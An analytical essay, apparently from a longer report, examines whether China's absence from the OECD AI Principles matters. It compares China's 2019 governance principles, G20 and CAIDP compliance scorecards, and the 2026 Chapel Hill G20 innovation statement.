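Six days after the OECD adopted the Principles, Fortune (2019) called them "mostly fluffy stuff" and likened them to a bureaucrat's version of motherhood and apple pie. Nobody is against inclusive growth or responsible transparency, so a government gives up nothing by supporting them. If that is right, the fact that China did not sign is as uninformative as its signature would have been.

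More sympathetic observers made the point more mildly. After a discussion in June 2019, the industry group DigitalEurope (2019) reported that "broad-brush agreements" felt like the easier part and that consistent implementation around the world would be far harder. The Global Solutions Initiative found that sets of AI norms had multiplied quickly while the governance to back them was "still lacking". Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, sees the difficulty in the goal itself, since what it means to harness AI "for good" is still open to debate. The last two criticisms concern AI norms in general more than particular OECD or G20 clauses, but they apply readily to a text that asks for "human-centred values" and leaves democratic values undefined.

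Singapore is a good example for the sceptics. Its representative in Berlin called high-level principles an important "yet insufficient step" and described the country's own framework, which gives companies detailed guidance on putting AI ethics into practice. Singapore adopted that framework in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted the Principles. It signed the Principles only later, so the list of signatories in May 2019 did not reflect its policy.

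The same problem arises in France, a democracy. In 2020, a year after France signed, its digital minister wanted to experiment with facial recognition before deciding how to limit it, according to Emerj. The Principles cover privacy and safeguards but do not specify which uses of the technology are acceptable. An experiment in France is very different from mass surveillance in China, but a reader needs other laws and standards to determine where the line between them falls.

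The OECD defends the Principles by arguing that non-binding wording can later become binding law. Its 1980 privacy guidelines were not binding either, and European legislators drew on them for the GDPR. Sheehan gave Japan Spotlight a newer example, the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, which is now part of an enforceable law, the EU's AI Act. The OECD has also compared national AI strategies with the Principles and found "significant commonalities". By then, 41 Adherents had a strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

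The definition is the better evidence, because legislators took specific words from a specific text. It still does not fully answer the sceptics, because it is not one of the five principles and the G20 annex omits it. Its adoption therefore does not show how much China's acceptance mattered. The comparison of strategies is weaker evidence. Most of the strategies cover inclusive growth, research funding and skills, which governments would probably have included anyway, and matches are easier to find for a general text. Even Fortune called it "undeniably better" for the United States to join other nations in such frameworks than to stay out.

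### Where the views part

Kratsios's case depends on China either understanding the shared principles differently or rejecting them in practice. The case for a shared minimum requires countries to agree on what the principles mean at least enough to work together.

Another question is whether accepting the Principles changes conduct. The sceptics say it does not. If they are right, both the American and the OECD positions lose much of their point, because an entrance test is of little use if passing it requires no change, and so is a benchmark that nobody has to meet.

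The last question is which forum should set the rules. Evidence about who takes part in each forum and what it produces cannot settle whether giving every state a seat matters more than agreement on democratic values.

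## What the record shows about shared values, conduct and the choice of forum

### The shared words in China's own principles

On 17 June 2019, soon after the Tsukuba meeting, an expert committee under China's science ministry published Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence. The committee had no foreign governments to satisfy, so its document is a better guide to official Chinese thinking than a text that China accepted from others. The eight principles are harmony and human-friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

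Much of what the committee asked for overlaps with the G20 text. It wanted developers to remove bias and discrimination from data and algorithms, protect personal privacy, and make systems more transparent and traceable. A company that did so would meet a good part of principle 1.2, the clause on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

The committee's principles differ from the OECD's in their political terms. The committee did not mention democratic values. It asked the people who build and use AI to obey the law, whereas "rule of law" in OECD principle 1.2 can also mean that law limits the government. Under its first heading, the committee made AI development conditional on the security of society and respect for 人类权益, roughly "the rights and interests of humanity". Some English versions translate this as "human rights", but the usual Chinese term for human rights is 人权. Chinese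 statutes use 权益 for the lawful rights and interests of consumers or workers, which the state defines.

This evidence comes from one document by one committee, and China's government has accepted the phrase "human rights" elsewhere. In 2021 the G20 leaders promised to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms" online, in a passage reproduced by CAIDP. Their November 2025 declaration also listed human rights among the issues that trustworthy AI has to address, according to Digital Policy Alert. If China has an objection, it is therefore not to the phrase itself.

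Reports of a world consensus on AI tend to leave out political terms. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) finds near-global agreement on "transparency, accountability, and fairness". *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (富, 2026), an article for the Chinese state outlet China Economic Net, quotes John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, making a similar claim in Shanghai in July 2026. The article's own examples of agreed principles are fairness, transparency, safety and human oversight. Neither list includes democracy. Democracies and China seem to mean roughly the same thing by the words for how an AI system should work, but there is little sign that they agree on what a government may do with one.

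### Police face recognition as a test

Neither the G20 text nor China's 2019 principles settles whether a police force may connect cameras across a city to face-recognition software and check every passer-by against a watch list.

| Text | A reading that forbids the system | A reading that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| G20 principle 1.2 | Scanning everyone breaches privacy and autonomy, and a watch list drawn up by ethnicity breaches non-discrimination | The clause bans no technology, asks only for safeguards "appropriate to the context", and may not cover state agencies |
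| China's 2019 principles | People should know about and choose how others use their data, and developers should remove discrimination | The security of society is a condition of AI development, and the privacy clause opposes illegal data collection, which a statute can make legal |

Under both the OECD Principles and the G20 text, whether police may use live face recognition depends on other laws. The EU, which adheres to the OECD Principles, restricted this use in its AI Act, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. In China the government can write the exceptions, and no independent court can strike them down.

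The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) praised the 2019 principles but asked G20 leaders to draw "red lines" against mass surveillance, social scoring and biometric identification, which it regards as violations of human rights. It probably would not have asked if governments already read principle 1.2 as a ban on these practices.

The G20 text still makes it easier to defend the reading that forbids Chinese surveillance than one that permits it. The text names dignity and autonomy, and principle 1.2 does not make public security a precondition. A critic of that surveillance can therefore quote a clause that China's government supported, although the G20 has no body to hear the complaint.

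### What the scorecards measure

Several organisations grade governments on AI policy, and two of them have graded China. None has directly tested whether the 2019 agreement changed how a government treats people.

The longest-running exercise is a joint project of the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto and RANEPA, a Russian state academy in Moscow. After each summit, analysts pick some of the leaders' promises and look for public evidence of action. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The analysts convert a score S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1), so a 0 becomes 50%.

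The *2019 G20 Osaka Summit Final Compliance Report* (Lopez and Popova, 2020) assessed 19 of the leaders' 128 commitments, but not the one to a human-centred approach to AI. China and the United States each averaged 71% for compliance, below the group's 79%, on subjects such as trade, health and climate. The assessed commitment closest to AI was to make different countries' data rules work together, on which the United States scored +1 and China 0.

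Two years later in Rome, G20 leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles". The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) scored members separately on this promise. It gave full marks to ten members, including China and the United States, and 0 to nine, including Canada, Germany, South Korea and Russia. South Africa got −1, and the average was 73%.

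The analysts graded governments on the five recommendations, which the G20 had only noted in 2019, and not on the five principles, so China's +1 does not measure its record on human rights. They asked whether a government had taken strong action on each recommendation (research, infrastructure, policy, skills and international co-operation) and whether some of that action helped small firms or start-ups. Australia missed the full mark because it lacked support for small firms, although the analysts credited it with strong action in all five areas.

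Some of the evidence was also only loosely related to the subject. The entry for Canada includes a police request for AI software to help decrypt suspects' files. For the United States, the analysts listed a meeting of the AUKUS defence partnership, and for Britain a grant to develop a power station in space. Under this method, a government that spends heavily on technology will do well regardless of how it uses the results.

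To comply with the next AI pledge, made in New Delhi in 2023, members only had to promote international co-operation and further talks on governing AI. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave every member +1, so its scores on this pledge do not distinguish between China, the United States and Canada.

CAIDP's index bears more directly on the disputed clause. Its 2026 edition rates 90 countries on 12 metrics of democratic values in AI policy and sorts them into five tiers. In *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, CAIDP's director, Rotenberg (2026), places China in Tier IV (limited alignment), with Russia and India. The United States has dropped to Tier III, which Rotenberg attributes to the Trump administration's retreat from international commitments and its repeal of President Biden's order on AI. In *States help buoy US's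 ranking in global AI policy index*, which almost certainly refers to the same index, Whitford (2026) suggests that state laws kept the country from falling further.

Four of CAIDP's metrics record only whether a country has endorsed a particular text, and one of those texts is the OECD AI Principles. Not being an Adherent may therefore directly lower China's rating, which makes the index a poor test of whether adherence changes conduct. Another metric gives credit for endorsing the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which CAIDP campaigned for. The metrics have also been revised over the years, so a country's rating can change without any change in its policies.

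The two assessments can differ even on implementation. An earlier edition of CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea the top marks for implementing the OECD Principles. For roughly the same period, Dawe and colleagues rated Canada and South Korea only partially compliant with the G20 version, and China fully compliant.

In 2026 the OECD added its own measure, the OECD.AI Index. An expert group developed it over two years, and its five components follow the five recommendations to governments. It covers only OECD members so far, which leaves China out, and the OECD does not intend it as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation. The index is annual and started seven years after the Principles were adopted, so it has no baseline from before them.

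| Measure | What it grades | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez and Popova, after Osaka | 19 commitments, none on the AI Principles | 71% | 71% |
| Dawe and colleagues, after Rome | Action on the five recommendations, with help for small firms | +1 | +1 |
| G20 Research Group, after New Delhi | Promoting co-operation and talks on AI governance | +1 | +1 |
| CAIDP index, 2026 | Democratic values in AI policy | Tier IV | Tier III |
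| OECD.AI Index, 2026 | The five recommendations | Not covered | Covered, without a rank |

China does as well as the United States when analysts count programmes, but it does worse when they look for protections of rights. This gap fits the view that China accepted the principles without adopting their political content, but it would look the same if China had never accepted them.

### Laws that fit the Principles

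China has since passed rules that match parts of the G20 text. Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video in China must carry a visible notice and metadata that platforms can still read after someone copies the file. This requirement fits principle 1.3, under which people should know when they are dealing with AI. 富 presents it as an example of Chinese experience that other countries could borrow.

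China's labelling rule fits a G20 principle, but this does not show that the G20 agreement caused it. Evidence of that would include Chinese drafters citing the agreement, or a plan that changed after June 2019, and neither has turned up. China's regulators also had their own reasons for the rule, since a government that closely controls online information has an obvious use for labels that trace where content came from. The compliance scores don't establish causation either. Lopez and Popova count only what a member does after a summit, which shows that the action came later but not that the summit caused it.

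The EU borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system for its AI Act. There is no known comparable case of Chinese law borrowing from the five principles that China accepted.

American conduct casts doubt on how much signing the Principles matters. Donald Trump's first administration adopted them in 2019, and Rotenberg argues that his second has "effectively abandoned" American commitments on AI. That judgement covers more than the OECD text, which Kratsios had praised in 2019 for its light touch. Still, if a signatory can change course this far without formal consequence, we can infer little from China's missing signature about how it would have behaved had it signed.

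### Geneva, Shanghai and Washington

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Days later in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), 富 reported.

The UN meeting gave China the universal forum it had asked for, but the OECD still had a role. The OECD had sent a submission in April offering to help make national approaches to AI compatible. The OECD also lists the material of its own that a UN scientific panel used in a preliminary report of 1 July, including the OECD.AI Index, GPAI and a database of AI incidents. Since the UN's experts take some of their evidence from the OECD, the choice between the two bodies is less stark than Chinese officials' talk of a "main channel" suggests.

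WAICO's appeal seems to be practical. Around the signing, according to 富, China promised:

- 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years;
- centres for applying AI, to be built with the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN and other regional groups;
- an AI weather-warning system called Mazu in 30 countries.

A poor country may reasonably prefer that to GPAI, which has an annual fee and a human rights test. A Tsinghua University scholar said that WAICO's core objectives included sustainable development, such as green power and less water for data centres. The article, a state outlet's account of a Chinese initiative, does not mention human rights. WAICO is only a few months old and has no record to judge.

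Some of the rules come from international standards bodies. Higgins said that engineers from different countries were already working together there to turn principles into labels, certificates and test reports. In March 2026 a Swiss auditor certified nearly 100 sites of the Chinese company Huawei under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Chinese and Western firms can use the same standard even if their governments don't agree about democracy.

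The United States has become more selective about forums. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House listed the OECD with the UN, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that had proposed frameworks for AI. It supported work among like-minded nations, but complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition. It told American diplomats to argue for innovation and American values in such bodies, including the OECD, which Kratsios had presented in 2019 as a forum where democracies could form a united front.

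The administration has since withdrawn from other organisations, 66 by Rotenberg's count, some of them important for AI governance, though the United States remains a member of the OECD. In September 2026 it also agreed directly with China to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Chapel Hill as a second Tsukuba

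The closest comparison to the 2019 agreement is the G20 ministers' meeting hosted by the United States in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which ended on 2 September 2026. China again joined a consensus on technology, but the wording differed from that of 2019.

In their statement, the ministers of the G20 (2026) "acknowledge" the group's earlier work on AI, "including the G20 AI Principles". This does little more than note that the principles exist, whereas in 2019 the ministers committed to an approach guided by them, and in 2021 the G20's leaders promised to advance them.

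The ministers also agreed on the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which never mention AI by name. They are advice to governments on getting inventions from the laboratory to the market:

- pay for basic research and draw in private money;
- let companies test products under relaxed rules, with supervision;
- use existing regulators where possible, and write new rules only for gaps;
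- weigh what society loses when a technology arrives late.

Neither document contains the terms "human rights", "democratic" or "rule of law". Both refer to "fundamental freedoms" and call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technology. The Carolina Principles refer only to freedoms that members have already committed to, so the clause adds no new commitment. "Non-discriminatory", which concerned the treatment of people in principle 1.2, now describes market competition. Privacy, transparency and accountability still appear, mostly in passages about data, procurement and public services.

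The timing suggests that the United States was at least as responsible as China for the removal of the political words. China had accepted "human rights" in the leaders' declaration of November 2025, at a summit in South Africa that the United States boycotted. The words disappeared ten months later, when the United States was the host. This is an inference from which countries were present, not from any account of the negotiations. The sovereignty clause does suit China, whose expert committee had already wanted international AI rules to respect each country's own principles and practices in 2019.

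American priorities are visible elsewhere. Intellectual property and reciprocal markets, which Kratsios had counted among democratic principles in 2019, came up at Chapel Hill. Ministers recognised the importance of enforcing trade-secret protections and said they would seek to address forced technology transfer and unnecessary requirements to store data locally. American officials had long made such complaints about China, and China agreed to the wording, with qualifications about each country's laws.

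In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result "a historic moment of unity." TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes the common ground as caution about creating entirely new regulatory systems for AI. The United States and China do agree on this, but their agreement concerns how much to regulate and leaves open what the rules should protect.

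Rotenberg had argued in May that sovereignty over AI is legitimate when it lets people contest an AI decision in their own courts, but becomes a problem when it shields surveillance from outside scrutiny. The Chapel Hill clause covers both uses equally.

China's consent to the Chapel Hill statement was more than a formality. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that in the same week China only partly agreed to a statement by G20 finance ministers, because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt. China withholds agreement when a text affects its economic interests, even in a forum where it likes to appear co-operative. Its consent to the Chapel Hill statement therefore suggests that it found little there to fear, and the same may have been true of the annex in 2019.

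The G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a golf resort near Miami. They can welcome the Carolina Principles, as the leaders at Osaka welcomed the AI principles in 2019. They will also have to decide whether to mention the 2019 principles.
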